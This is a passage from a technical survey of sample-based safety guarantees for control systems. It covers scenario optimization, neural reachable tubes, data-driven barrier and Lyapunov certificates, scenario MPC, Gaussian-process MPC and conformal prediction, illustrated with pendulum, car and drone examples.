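A state is safe if W(x) > 0, so the level set W(x) = 0 separates safe starting states from unsafe ones. W solves a partial differential equation, and the classical method computes it on a grid. With 100 grid points per state variable, a system with nine state variables needs 10¹⁸ points. In practice, the method can handle only about five state variables.

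DeepReach, a toolbox by Bansal and Tomlin, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an approximate value. Training adjusts the network to satisfy the differential equation as closely as possible at many points. The network also supplies a controller, which chooses the input that raises the value fastest. But the approximation has errors, so some states with a positive learned value are unsafe.

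Lin and Bansal first corrected these errors by accepting only states with a learned value above some positive level c, rather than every state with a value above zero. They chose c by simulating the learned controller from random states and raising the level until no sampled state above it led to a failure. A single state with a badly overestimated value could then raise c enough to exclude a large safe region.

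In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) therefore allow some failures. They draw N starting states from the region above c, simulate the controller from each one, and apply the binomial bound to the number of failures. Their main example has three cars that drive at constant speed and must not come too close to each other. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading, so the system has nine state variables.

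They used 3,684,118 runs, the number that the zero-failure bound requires for ε = 10⁻⁵ and β = 10⁻¹⁶. With no failures allowed, the certified region had a volume of 0.56, apparently as a share of the state space. Accepting a risk of 0.026% instead of 0.001% raised the volume to 0.81. That risk corresponds to 731 failed runs. Because β is 10⁻¹⁶, trying a thousand risk levels on the same runs would still leave a total error probability of only 10⁻¹³.

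Lin and Bansal also derived their bound from conformal prediction. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) found this step to be incorrect, but the binomial bound for a fixed region does not need it.

Moving the level cannot help much if the network ranks states in the wrong order. Lin and Bansal's second improvement is to retrain the network on simulated runs to predict how close the learned controller comes to failure. The training penalizes overestimates of safety 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates. The table shows the certified volume for ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

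| Problem | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last problem, the original network had no region that met the required risk level, although its controller could land the rocket safely from many states. The main cause was errors in the value estimates, and retraining corrected enough of them to certify part of the safe region.

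The guarantee for a neural tube covers whole runs because it uses the smallest value of ℓ over the run. ε limits the share of starting states in the certified region from which the learned controller fails, weighted by the engineer's sampling distribution. For the three cars, retraining changed the region most where one car was between the other two, a case Lin and Bansal think is harder for the network to learn. Cars that often start in that position could fail far more often than the overall bound. The simulations contained no disturbances, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

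## Can samples produce a barrier or Lyapunov certificate?

To certify a neural reachable tube, the engineer has to simulate each run to its end. Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions turn a question about whole runs into one about single steps. Both assign a number to every state. If that number never rises from one step to the next, a run that starts at a low value can never reach a high one.

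### From single steps to a scenario program

Let x be a state of the closed loop and x⁺ the state one step later. For the pendulum with the wind off and the mass and friction fixed, x consists of the rod's angle and speed. A barrier certificate is a function B that satisfies

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state,
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state,
- B(x⁺) ≤ B(x) for every state.

A Lyapunov function U proves stability. If x = 0 is the target, such as the rod upright and at rest, U must satisfy

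- U(0) = 0, and U(x) > 0 for every other state,
- U(x⁺) < U(x) for every state except 0.

The state approaches the target if U and the closed-loop dynamics are continuous and the trajectory cannot leave the region where the inequalities hold.

Only the last inequality in each list depends on how the system moves. To find a barrier certificate from samples, the engineer writes B as a weighted sum of fixed functions, B(x) = θ₁b₁(x) + … + θₚbₚ(x), draws N states, observes the successor of each and solves

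minimize μ over θ and μ, subject to B(xᵢ⁺) − B(xᵢ) ≤ μ for i = 1, …, N.

The first two barrier inequalities and some limits on the weights apply in every scenario. The program is convex even if a neural network controls the system, because θ enters each constraint linearly. It requires only pairs of states and their successor states, not a model. The same approach works for Lyapunov functions.

A degree-four polynomial B in the pendulum's angle and speed has 15 weights, so d = 16, counting μ. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the explicit formula gives 5,964 sampled states. If the optimum μ* is zero or negative, B rises in the next step from at most 1% of states, with confidence 1 − β. If μ* is positive, no function of the chosen form fits the samples. That doesn't prove the system unsafe, because barrier certificates are generally only a sufficient condition for safety, as Samari and colleagues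 note.

### Why a bad 1% of states can ruin every run

The 1% refers to states drawn from the engineer's distribution, and a run does not visit states according to that distribution. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2023), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, illustrate the problem with a system on the interval from 0 to 1:

x⁺ = x/2 if x > w, and x⁺ = x/2 + 1/2 if x ≤ w.

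Let w be 0.001. A uniformly drawn x has only a 0.1% chance of jumping upwards in the next step. But repeated halving eventually brings every run below w, so every run jumps.

A function can satisfy the barrier certificate inequalities at almost every state even when the system is unsafe. Suppose runs of this system start between 0 and 0.25, and states from 0.5 upwards are unsafe. The function B(x) = 4x − 1 satisfies the first two inequalities everywhere and the third for 99.9% of states, but every run becomes unsafe within nine steps.

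The same can happen to the pendulum. Suppose the engineer draws angles uniformly within 30 degrees of upright and speeds uniformly up to 60 degrees per second in either direction. The states within 3 degrees of upright and slower than 6 degrees per second make up 1% of this region. If the network brings the rod towards upright from every starting angle, all runs enter that 1%, and if it then outputs a wrong torque there that throws the rod over, they all fail. If the bad 1% instead lies in a corner that no run visits, all runs succeed. The one-step bound is correct in both cases.

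One-step sampling also wastes recorded data. The steps of one run are not independent, so the engineer may have to discard most of each recording, as Coppola and colleagues point out.

In some systems, one-step guarantees do hold over many steps. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues, 2026) tests this on systems observed once per cycle, including a simple model of a two-legged walker observed at each footfall. The procedure draws 2,000 states from a candidate ellipsoid, keeps those still inside after one step, fits the smallest ellipsoid around them and repeats. It then uses 2,000 new states to bound the share that leaves in one step. For the walker, the bound averaged 4.6% with β = 10⁻⁹.

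They then followed states from the final ellipsoids for up to 20 steps. For the walker, the share outside the ellipsoid fell as the number of steps grew. In another example, the share rose after the second step. The true invariant set there consists of two touching discs, and outside them every step moves the state 30% further from the centre. A state that starts inside the ellipsoid but outside the discs can therefore take a step or two to leave the ellipsoid. They also checked only the state after the last step, so a run that left at step 3 and was back inside by step 20 counted as a success.

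### Sampling whole trajectories

The first repair treats a whole run as one scenario. Coppola and colleagues divide the state space into regions and record the sequence of regions that each run visits during H steps. They then bound the probability that a new run produces a sequence not yet seen. The bound covers only H steps. In the halving example, two-step runs would almost never show a jump, although longer runs always do.

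In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (2025), Rickard, Abate and Margellos train a neural network as the barrier certificate B for runs of T steps. With the values 0 and 1 used above, their condition requires B to rise by less than 1/T at each step, so B cannot get from 0 to 1 in T steps. A run counts as a failure if B rises by 1/T or more at any step. Every unsafe run is such a failure, so a bound on the probability of failure also bounds the probability of an unsafe run.

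The training problem isn't convex, so the method keeps a list of the runs that determine the network. It normally follows the gradient for the worst run on the list. When another run has at least as large a violation and its gradient points against this one, the method follows the other run's gradient instead and adds that run to the list. The listed runs are enough to reproduce the final network, and a complexity bound converts their number into a risk level. If some runs still violate the condition at the end, the method removes the listed runs and trains again on the rest. The removed runs still count towards the complexity.

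The table shows average results for 1,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁵, next to the results of a direct test that only checks whether each run stayed safe.

| System | Bound from certificate | Bound from direct test | Time for certificate | Time for direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables, always safe | 4.4% | 1.1% | 2.1 h | 6 s |
| Eight state variables, always safe | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.3 s | 2.3 s |
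| Two state variables, sometimes unsafe | 38.7% | 3.8% | 9 h | 4.4 s |

The difficulty depends more on the shape of the problem than on its dimension. In the first system, runs approach the unsafe set before turning away, so the procedure had to remove many of them before it found a certificate. In the last system, about 1.3% of runs are unsafe, and the certificate's bound is about 30 times that rate.

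The direct test gives a tighter bound in all three cases, so an engineer who only needs a failure probability has no reason to train a certificate. Rickard and colleagues argue that a certificate is useful in itself and could later help design controllers. Their method checks the inequalities for the initial and unsafe sets only at a dense set of points. A strict guarantee would need a proof that the network also satisfies them between those points.

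A physical system moves continuously, and a recording at discrete instants can miss a brief rise in B. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, therefore require the average slope of B between recorded instants to stay below its limit by a margin of

τ · m · (g·K + m·G).

Here τ is the longest gap between recorded instants, m is the highest speed at which the state can move, and g is the steepest slope of B. K limits how fast the system's velocity changes from one state to another, and G does the same for the gradient of B. The factor in brackets limits how much the slope of B can change per unit of distance. The state moves at most τ·m between two recorded instants, so recording twice as often halves the required margin.

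For a jet engine model with two state variables, 1,000 trajectories gave a risk bound of 1.5% with 99% confidence. Computing the certificate took about six minutes.

### Adding a Lipschitz margin

The second repair keeps one-step samples but requires a margin large enough to cover the states between them. Suppose B(x⁺) − B(x) changes by at most L times the distance between two states. L is called a Lipschitz constant. Let the covering radius ϱ be the largest distance from any state to the nearest sample. Since B(x⁺) − B(x) is at most μ* at every sample, it is at most μ* + Lϱ at every state. If

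μ* + Lϱ ≤ 0,

the inequality holds everywhere, and the certificate is valid for all runs. With samples on a grid, this conclusion involves no probability at all.

With L = 10 and μ* = −0.5, ϱ can be at most 0.05. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, a grid with ten points per axis achieves this on a unit cube. For n state variables, the grid has 10ⁿ points, which is 100 for the pendulum and a trillion for a drone with twelve state variables.

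A margin of 0.5 is also more than many systems allow. When the rod is upright and at rest, x⁺ = x, so B does not change and no margin is possible. The engineer can again let B rise by up to c per step, with cT below 1, and apply the margin to B(x⁺) − B(x) − c, which equals −c at rest. Over the pendulum's 200 steps, c must be below 0.005, so the margin cannot be much larger than 0.005. With L = 10, the grid then needs about 1,000 points per axis, or a million in total. A Lyapunov function likewise has no margin at the target state, so the engineer has to exclude a small neighbourhood of the target and analyze it separately, for example with a linear model.

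Random samples can replace the grid. With confidence 1 − β, the scenario theorem limits to ε the probability of the set where B(x⁺) − B(x) exceeds μ*. If the difference exceeded μ* + Lr at some state, it would exceed μ* at every state within distance r. For uniform samples on the unit cube, the smallest such neighbourhood is at a corner and has probability rⁿ, so setting ε = rⁿ ensures that the difference is at most μ* + Lr everywhere. With r = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁶ and 16 design variables, this takes about 24,000 samples for two state variables and 9.5 million for four. A grid needs only 100 and 10,000 points, but the engineer must be able to start the system at each of them.

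Rickard and colleagues compared their discrete-time method with a random-sampling method of this kind by Nejati and colleagues. For a motor with two state variables, Nejati's method used 257,149 state pairs and certified with 99% confidence that every trajectory is safe. Rickard's method used 1,000 trajectories and certified with the same confidence that at most 1% of trajectories are unsafe. For a system with four state variables, 10¹⁹ state pairs were too few for Nejati's method to give any useful confidence, while Rickard's method gave a risk bound of 2.0% with β = 10⁻⁵ from 1,000 trajectories.

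Obtaining L requires some knowledge of the system. If B changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, and one step of the closed loop stretches distances by at most a factor of 1.5, then L is at most 4 × (1.5 + 1) = 10. The engineer can compute the 4 from the formula for B, but the 1.5 depends on the physics and the neural network controller. Multiplying bounds on how much each layer stretches distances gives a valid bound for the network, but often one that is far too large.

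If the system is a black box, the engineer can only estimate the Lipschitz constant L from observed slopes between pairs of samples. The largest observed slope never exceeds the true L and may be much smaller. Some methods fit a statistical distribution to the largest slopes to estimate their upper limit, but this also relies on assumptions about unobserved slopes.

For the halving system with B(x) = 4x − 1, the difference B(x⁺) − B(x) is −2x for every x above 0.001. Sampling ten evenly spaced states from 0.05 to 0.95 gives μ* = −0.1, an estimated L of 2 and ϱ = 0.05. The sum μ* + Lϱ is zero, so the certificate appears valid everywhere, although every run becomes unsafe. The same happens with 499 evenly spaced states. No finite L exists because the true system has a jump, but the estimate is finite because all the sampled states lie on one side of it. With an estimated L, the guarantee holds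 only if the estimate is high enough, and the confidence 1 − β does not cover that condition.

### Systems with random disturbances

With wind, a state has many possible successors, so a barrier certificate can limit the average of B over them. If B is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe set, and rises by at most c per step on average, then a run from x₀ becomes unsafe within T steps with probability at most B(x₀) + cT.

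A single successor is not enough to estimate an average, so the engineer draws N states and then M disturbances for each. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, question how several earlier papers used Chebyshev's inequality to bound the error of the average over M disturbances. The inequality applies to a function fixed before sampling, but the optimizer chooses B using the sampled disturbances and may select a function whose sampled averages happen to be too low.

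Wu and colleagues avoid Lipschitz constants, but their guarantees cover only one step. Their simplest certificate uses independent pairs of one state and one disturbance. With confidence 1 − β, at least 95% of the states in the safe region have at least a 95% chance of staying there in the next step. To prove this, they show that a random pair violates the barrier inequality with probability at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If more than 5% of states had more than a 5% chance of leaving, that probability would exceed 0.0025. With β = 10⁻⁶ and four weights in the barrier function, the certificate requires 15,053 pairs.

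The barrier function is unnecessary here. If all its weights are zero, it is constant inside the safe region, and the program succeeds exactly when every sampled successor stays inside. The engineer can check the successors instead, and by the zero-failure bound, 5,520 pairs are enough.

A second certificate uses several disturbances per state. For p weights, the sample sizes are

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + p + 1) and M ≥ ln(1/((1 − l)q)) / (2a²),

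where a is the permitted chance of leaving, and l and q are numbers between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. The guarantee covers at least a share 1 − ε/(lq) of states. With ε = 0.01, a = 0.05, l = 0.2 and q = 0.999, the same guarantee as before takes 3,764 states with 45 disturbances each.

Most of the 45 come from using Hoeffding's inequality, and a direct calculation shows that five are enough. A state with more than a 5% chance of leaving fails at least one of five tests with probability above 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If more than 5% of states were like this, over 1.1% of scenarios would fail, but the scenario theorem limits that share to 1%.

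The third certificate works with averages, so it can tolerate disturbances that sometimes drive the system out of the safe region. It gives each state its own bound on the probability of staying safe. In a model of two interacting species, such disturbances make the first two methods fail, but the third still gives useful bounds from 27,164 states with 631 disturbances each.

Wu and colleagues suggest reapplying the one-step guarantee at every step while the system runs. But the guarantee leaves out up to 5% of states, and nothing limits how often a run visits them. The pendulum that always passes through its bad 1% of states would satisfy the guarantee and still fail on every run.

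### Hard bounds or samples for stochastic differential equations

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, compare sampling with a method that covers every state. They study stochastic differential equations, which describe continuous motion under random noise, and assume the equations are known. Their certificate is a neural network B that is never negative, at most 1 on the initial set and at least b on the unsafe set. Outside the goal and unsafe sets, its expected rate of change must be negative. The system then reaches the goal before the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − 1/b, which is 95% for b = 20.

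The hard method divides the state space into cells and computes bounds on B and its expected rate of change over each cell. Training minimizes the violations of these bounds. Once the violations reach zero, the inequalities hold at every state.

The scenario method first trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then freezes all layers except the last. B is linear in the last layer's weights, so a linear program can choose these weights and the largest possible b from sampled states. Without the linear program, the pretrained network violated at least one sampled constraint in every case.

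The table gives results for geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of random growth, with a million samples and β = 10⁻⁹. The two methods ran on different computers.

| State variables | Cells, hard method | Time, hard method | Time, scenario method | States possibly in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s | 92 s | 0.013% |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 min | 93 s | 0.013% |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 min | 31 s | 0.0056% |
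| 5 | 342,208 | 32 h | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| 10 | Not attempted | Not attempted | 94 s | 0.013% |

The hard method certified a success probability of at least 95% in each case it completed. An earlier method that trains first and verifies afterwards ran out of memory with three state variables. The hard method can also train a controller together with its certificate. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems with two or three state variables, including a tilt-rotor aircraft, which took about 23 hours.

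The success probabilities of 99.9% or more reported for the scenario method hold only if the inequalities are also true in the small set of states that the samples may have missed. In ten dimensions, that set can be wide even if its volume is small. If the engineer draws states uniformly from a cube, a smaller cube 41% as wide in every direction takes up only 0.013% of the volume.

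## How are scenarios used in predictive control with a learned model?

An engineer computes a barrier or Lyapunov certificate before the system runs, whereas model predictive control (MPC) does most of its computation while the system runs, by repeatedly replanning. Earlier examples used networks that imitate an MPC planner. Scenarios can also be included in the planning problem itself, with a new batch at every step.

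### One step of scenario MPC

In *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization*, Calafiore and Fagiano proposed an early scenario-based predictive controller for linear systems with uncertain parameters and disturbances. In *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013) worked out how few scenarios such a controller needs.

1. Measure the current state.
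2. Draw K random disturbance sequences, each as long as the planning horizon.
3. Find the one input sequence that has the lowest average cost and keeps the state within its limits in all K predicted runs.
4. Apply the first input, then start again.

Close to upright, the pendulum is roughly linear. With a horizon of one second, the third step chooses 20 torques that must work for K sequences of 20 gusts. This is a convex scenario program, so the bound on the mean violation probability applies:

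E[V] ≤ ρ/(K + 1),

where ρ is the largest possible number of support constraints. With 20 planned inputs, ρ is at most 20, and an average violation of 5% needs K = 399. A bound on the mean is enough here because the controller draws a new batch at every step, so lucky and unlucky batches average out over time. Keeping V below 5% at a given step with β = 10⁻⁶ would take 962 scenarios.

The pendulum needs far fewer than 399 scenarios. Only the first torque reaches the motor, so only the constraint on the next state matters in the closed loop, and that constraint depends on one torque instead of 20. Schildbach and colleagues prove that ρ for this constraint is at most the number of inputs per step, however long the horizon. The pendulum has one input per step, so ρ is 1 and K drops from 399 to 19.

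In a test on a system with two state variables, two inputs and a permitted violation rate of 10%, the method also needed 19 scenarios, and the state broke its limits in 9.87% of 10,000 steps. Earlier scenario controllers needed about 400 scenarios for the same task and broke the limits in only about 0.05% of steps, far below the permitted rate. Drawing 1,295 scenarios and discarding 100 hardly changed the average cost, but reduced its standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.42, because a single unusual sequence no longer determined the plan.

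### Why an average over time is not a bound on a run

The theorem bounds the expected share of time steps at which the state violates its constraints. This suits the two applications that Schildbach and colleagues mention, room temperature in a building and stress in wind turbine blades, where an occasional violation does little harm. The theorem also assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent, which real gusts often are not.

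For the pendulum, a 5% violation rate per step means an average of ten violations in a 200-step run. As with errors per camera frame, the share of runs with at least one violation could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on how the violations cluster. To limit the probability of any violation during the run to 5%, the engineer can lower the average rate per step to 0.05/200, or 0.025%, which takes 3,999 scenarios at every step instead of 19.

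### When the next plan does not exist

All of this assumes that every planning problem has a solution. With 19 scenarios, the real gust can be worse than all the sampled ones about once in 20 steps, or once a second. Suppose such a gust leaves the rod at 29 degrees, moving outwards at 60 degrees per second. Within the next twentieth of a second it will reach about 32 degrees, and the motor is too weak to prevent it. The planning problem then has no solution, so the controller has no input to apply. The same can happen without a strong gust, if the new batch contains a harsher sequence than the previous one did.

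A controller is recursively feasible if a solution at one step ensures that one exists at the next. If a controller lacks this property, the simplest remedy is a soft constraint, which lets the plan exceed a limit by some amount h and adds a penalty proportional to h to the cost. The problem then always has a solution, but if the limit is 30 degrees and h is 2 degrees, the guarantee covers a limit of 32 degrees.

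*Scenario-Based Probabilistic Reachable Sets for Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Hewing and Zeilinger, 2020) keeps the original limits and does the sampling before the system runs. In a linear system, the state is the sum of a nominal part, which the planner controls, and an error, which depends only on the disturbances and a fixed feedback law. The engineer can therefore simulate the error in advance and find, for each time step, a set that contains it with the required probability. The planner then only has to keep the nominal state far enough inside the limits to leave room for this error.

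The planning constraints are then deterministic. As with Clement and colleagues' backup plans, the previous plan, shifted and extended by one step, is always a valid next plan. This requires the nominal state to continue from the previous plan even when the measured state differs. The measurement still affects the plan through the cost function.

The example is a crane that moves a hanging load in wind. The load may swing at most 0.08 radians to either side, and each of these two limits must hold with a probability of at least 90%. From 10,000 simulated wind sequences, the method could discard 820 for each limit with β = 10⁻⁷. This β applies to a single set, so the total for three sets at each of 200 steps is at most 6 × 10⁻⁵. In 10,000 new simulations, one limit held in at least 91.2% of runs at every step, and the other in at least 94.3%. Planning took about 20 milliseconds per step.

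Here too, the probability applies to each step separately. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) also tightens the constraints in advance and proves recursive feasibility and a bound that covers all steps of a run jointly.

A third remedy is to make the controller slow down before it reaches a dead end. In *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions* (do Nascimento, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2024), the planner drops the state limits and requires only that

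h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

for every sampled disturbance at the first step, where h is now the safety margin, much as in Akella and Ames's test. With γ = 0.2, a step may use up at most a fifth of the margin. Four drones that swap places form six pairs, so ρ is 6, and a 5% bound takes 119 scenarios. In the simulated flight, no drones collided.

A further test used γ = 0.9 and a 10% bound, with 100 flights of 90 steps. The average share of unsafe steps stayed below 10%, but the bound allows nine unsafe steps per flight. The barrier should make planning problems with no solution rarer, although do Nascimento and colleagues still have to assume that every problem has one.

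### Scenarios from measured prediction errors

So far the engineer has trusted the model and sampled only the disturbances. But a model learned from data also has errors, and the engineer can turn these into scenarios in two ways. The first is to record the differences between predictions and measurements and sample from these residuals. They include every source of error, but only under the conditions in which the engineer recorded them. The second is to use a model that includes an estimate of its uncertainty and sample alternative models from it. These extend to new conditions, but their accuracy depends on the assumptions behind them.

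Residuals suit data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) because it has no explicit model. DeePC relies on a lemma by Willems and three co-authors, which shows that if a linear system has no noise and its recorded inputs varied enough, every trajectory it can follow is a weighted sum of segments from one recording. The controller looks for weights that make this sum match the latest measurements and then follow the desired path. If the recording is noisy or the system is nonlinear, the predictions are somewhat wrong.

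The controller in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) stores the difference between each predicted output and the next measurement. If successive errors are correlated, it keeps only every second or third one, or fewer, so that the stored errors are roughly independent. To build a scenario, the controller draws one stored error for each step of the horizon and adds it to the prediction. The plan must stay within its limits in every scenario, but a soft constraint lets the controller relax those limits, with a penalty, when no plan can meet them. Zieglmeier et al. prove that a large enough penalty prevents any relaxation whenever the original limits are achievable.

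They tested the method on a linear model of a Boeing 747 and on a nonlinear system of two water tanks. The design variables are the weights, 961 for the aircraft and 176 for the tanks. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, the explicit formula gives 19,497 scenarios for the aircraft and 3,797 for the tanks. The main tests used 50 and 20, respectively, so the theorem as stated does not cover them.

The formula is more pessimistic than necessary here because the sampled errors only shift the limits on the outputs, as in the problems that Gallo and colleagues study. The aircraft has two outputs, each with an upper and a lower limit at each of 20 planned steps, so at most 80 scenarios can matter. Using 80 in the formula gives a requirement of 1,877 scenarios. The next step alone has four limits, so 50 scenarios are enough to keep its average violation at or below 4/51, or about 8%.

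These percentages refer to errors drawn from the store, not to the next real error. The aircraft's store holds 400 errors, and drawing 19,497 scenarios from it adds no information. Planning against all 400 would support a stronger claim about the real system. If the next error comes independently from the same source as the stored ones, the probability that it exceeds all of them in at least one of the four directions is at most 4/401, or about 1%.

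The table compares the method with standard DeePC. Tracking errors are root-mean-square errors in speed and climb rate for the aircraft tests and in water level for the tank test.

| Test | Violations, standard | Violations, with scenarios | Tracking error, standard | Tracking error, with scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at its limits | 82 | 0 | 0.74 and 0.35 | 1.08 and 0.80 |
| Aircraft, changing noise and wind | 97 | 11 | 2.27 and 1.95 | 2.46 and 2.02 |
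| Tanks near the limit | 397 | 40 | 2.71 | 0.66 |

The aircraft tracked its targets less closely because the targets lay right at the limits and the scenarios kept the aircraft away from those limits. In the tanks, the standard predictions were consistently off in one direction. The scenario version corrects this offset by also using the stored errors in its cost function. In the last two tests, the controller kept replacing old errors with new ones, and Zieglmeier and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply when the distribution of errors changes.

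Standard DeePC has no safety margin, so it was bound to break limits when set to operate at them. Zieglmeier and colleagues did not compare their method with a standard controller that keeps a fixed margin. Their scenarios also use one-step errors throughout the plan, although predictions usually get worse further ahead. Replanning at every step makes this less serious.

### Whole functions drawn from a Gaussian process

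A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel, which determines how smooth the functions are, and updates the distribution with measurements. The updated distribution, called the posterior, is narrow near measured points and wider elsewhere. For the pendulum, the unknown function could give the change in speed for each angle and torque.

*Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) draws whole functions from the learned model and plans one input sequence for all of them. This avoids the excess caution of earlier safe planners, which assumed the worst plausible function value at each step separately. The true function does not change during a run, so it cannot be high at one step and low at the next for the same angle and torque. A computer cannot store a function's infinitely many values, so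 the program draws a value only where the planner needs one. It then treats that value as another measurement, which keeps later draws from the same function consistent.

That version did not specify how many functions are enough, and it was not recursively feasible. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) solves both problems with the following procedure.

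1. Choose a tolerance η and draw N functions from the posterior, enough that at least one is probably within η of the true function everywhere.
2. Plan one input sequence that keeps the predicted state within its limits under every function, with a margin for η and for noise, and brings it to a safe terminal region.
3. Apply the first input and measure the new state.
4. Discard every function whose predictions have shifted by more than those of a function within η of the truth could. Plan again with the rest.

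The controller never draws new functions, so the list can only shrink. The old plan, moved forward one step, still works for every function that remains, so the controller is recursively feasible. The close function always passes the test in the last step, so it stays on the list.

The number of functions follows from a short argument. Let p be the probability that a single draw lands within η of the true function. All N draws miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which gives a condition of the same form as the zero-failure bound:

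N ≥ ln(2/β) / ln(1/(1 − p)), with p ≥ exp(−C − φ(η)).

Here exp(−φ(η)) is the probability that a function drawn before any measurements stays within η of zero everywhere. C accounts for the distance between the posterior's mean and the true function. The engineer computes C from the data and an assumed limit on the true function's norm, a measure of how large and irregular the function is. Half of β covers the chance that noise in the data makes C too small. If that noise has a known limit, ln(1/β) is enough.

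As η shrinks, N grows faster than any power of 1/η for the common squared-exponential kernel, and faster still for the rougher Matérn kernels. In a simulated lane change, Prajapat and colleagues predicted a car's path over 51 steps with 200, 20,000 and 20 million functions. The predicted region became tighter with each increase, and with enough functions it fitted inside the track. The region from an earlier worst-case method was already too large to be useful after 14 steps. The experiment only predicted the result of a fixed input sequence and did not use the 20 million functions for planning.

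They closed the loop in a pendulum simulation with 36 measured points. For η = 0.002 and β = 0.001, 70 functions were enough, corresponding to a p of about 9%. The controller brought the pendulum upright without breaking a limit. One planning iteration took about 105 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, but the simulated controller acts every 15 milliseconds, so planning would have to be about seven times faster to run in real time.

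The guarantee is stronger than scenario MPC's in that it has no ε. With probability at least 1 − β, the system stays within its limits at every step, indefinitely. This holds only if the true function belongs to the family that the kernel defines and has a norm below the assumed limit. The engineer must also know limits on the noise and on how quickly the dynamics vary with the state, and the first planning problem must have a solution. In both experiments, Prajapat and colleagues estimated p by counting how many draws fell close to the posterior's mean, so the 99.9% for the pendulum also depends on that estimate.

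Scenario methods for Gaussian processes instead assume that the true function is a random draw from the posterior. The prior must then be correct as a probability distribution. Prajapat and colleagues avoid this assumption but need the norm limit.

The distribution-free theorem requires no comparable assumption. Its scenarios come from the same source as future runs, so each one is new evidence about that source. In this method, the computer draws functions from the engineer's own model, so drawing a million more takes computing time but adds no information about the pendulum. Suppose the hinge sticks in a narrow range of angles between two measured points. The data and the sampled functions look the same as they would for a smooth hinge. But the true function's norm is much larger than the engineer assumed, so the computed N is too small, and a plan that is safe for all 70 sampled functions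 may fail when the rod reaches those angles.

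## How does the scenario approach differ from conformal prediction?

Planning with functions drawn from a Gaussian process is safe only if the engineer's assumptions about the unknown dynamics are correct. Conformal prediction avoids such assumptions by treating a learned model as a black box and measuring its errors on data it was not trained on. Vladimir Vovk and others developed the method in machine learning from the late 1990s. When an engineer uses it to set a single safety margin, the calculation is the same as in a scenario program with one variable. The two methods differ in the guarantee that users usually ask for and in how they handle designs with many variables.

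### From a predicted path to a safe plan

Suppose a robot has to cross a hall without coming within one metre of a pedestrian, and a neural network predicts the pedestrian's path 20 time steps ahead. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how to plan safely with such a network using split conformal prediction, which keeps the training data separate from the data used to set the safety margin.

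1. Train the network on some recorded paths and freeze it.
2. Run it on N other recorded paths, the calibration set. Give each path a score R, the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any step.
3. Sort the scores and let the margin c be the p-th smallest, where p is (1 − ε)(N + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new pedestrian, plan a route that stays at least 1 + c metres from every predicted position.

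If the new pedestrian's score is at most c, the robot keeps its distance throughout. The N + 1 scores are exchangeable, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank, and it exceeds c with probability at most ε.

A robot that replans at every step can use a smaller margin, because the guarantee then depends only on the errors one step ahead. Lindemann and colleagues assume that every planning problem has a solution and that the robot's movements do not influence the pedestrian.

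### What 99 recorded paths guarantee

With N = 99 and ε = 0.05, p is 95, so c is the fifth-largest score. A new score exceeds c only if it is among the five largest of the 100 scores, which happens with probability 5%. This probability is an average over both calibration sets and new pedestrians, and the conformal literature calls the guarantee marginal coverage.

Once the engineer has recorded the 99 paths, c is fixed and has its own violation probability V. If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, V follows a Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95 across calibration sets. The mean of V is 5%, but V exceeds 5% in about 44% of calibration sets and exceeds 10% in about 2.5% of them.

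The difference matters if a company calibrates once and installs the same margin in 10,000 robots, because an unlucky calibration set then affects all of them. If each robot has its own calibration set, the lucky and unlucky margins average out across the fleet.

For a high-confidence guarantee, the engineer can use the largest of the 99 scores instead of the fifth-largest. V then exceeds 5% in only 0.6% of calibration sets. Lindemann and colleagues call this kind of guarantee calibration-conditional. Their simplest formula for it raises the quantile level from 1 − ε to

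1 − ε + √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, this formula requires at least about 2,800 paths to give a finite margin. The Beta distribution requires 270, the same number as the zero-failure bound. The average guarantee requires only 19 paths.

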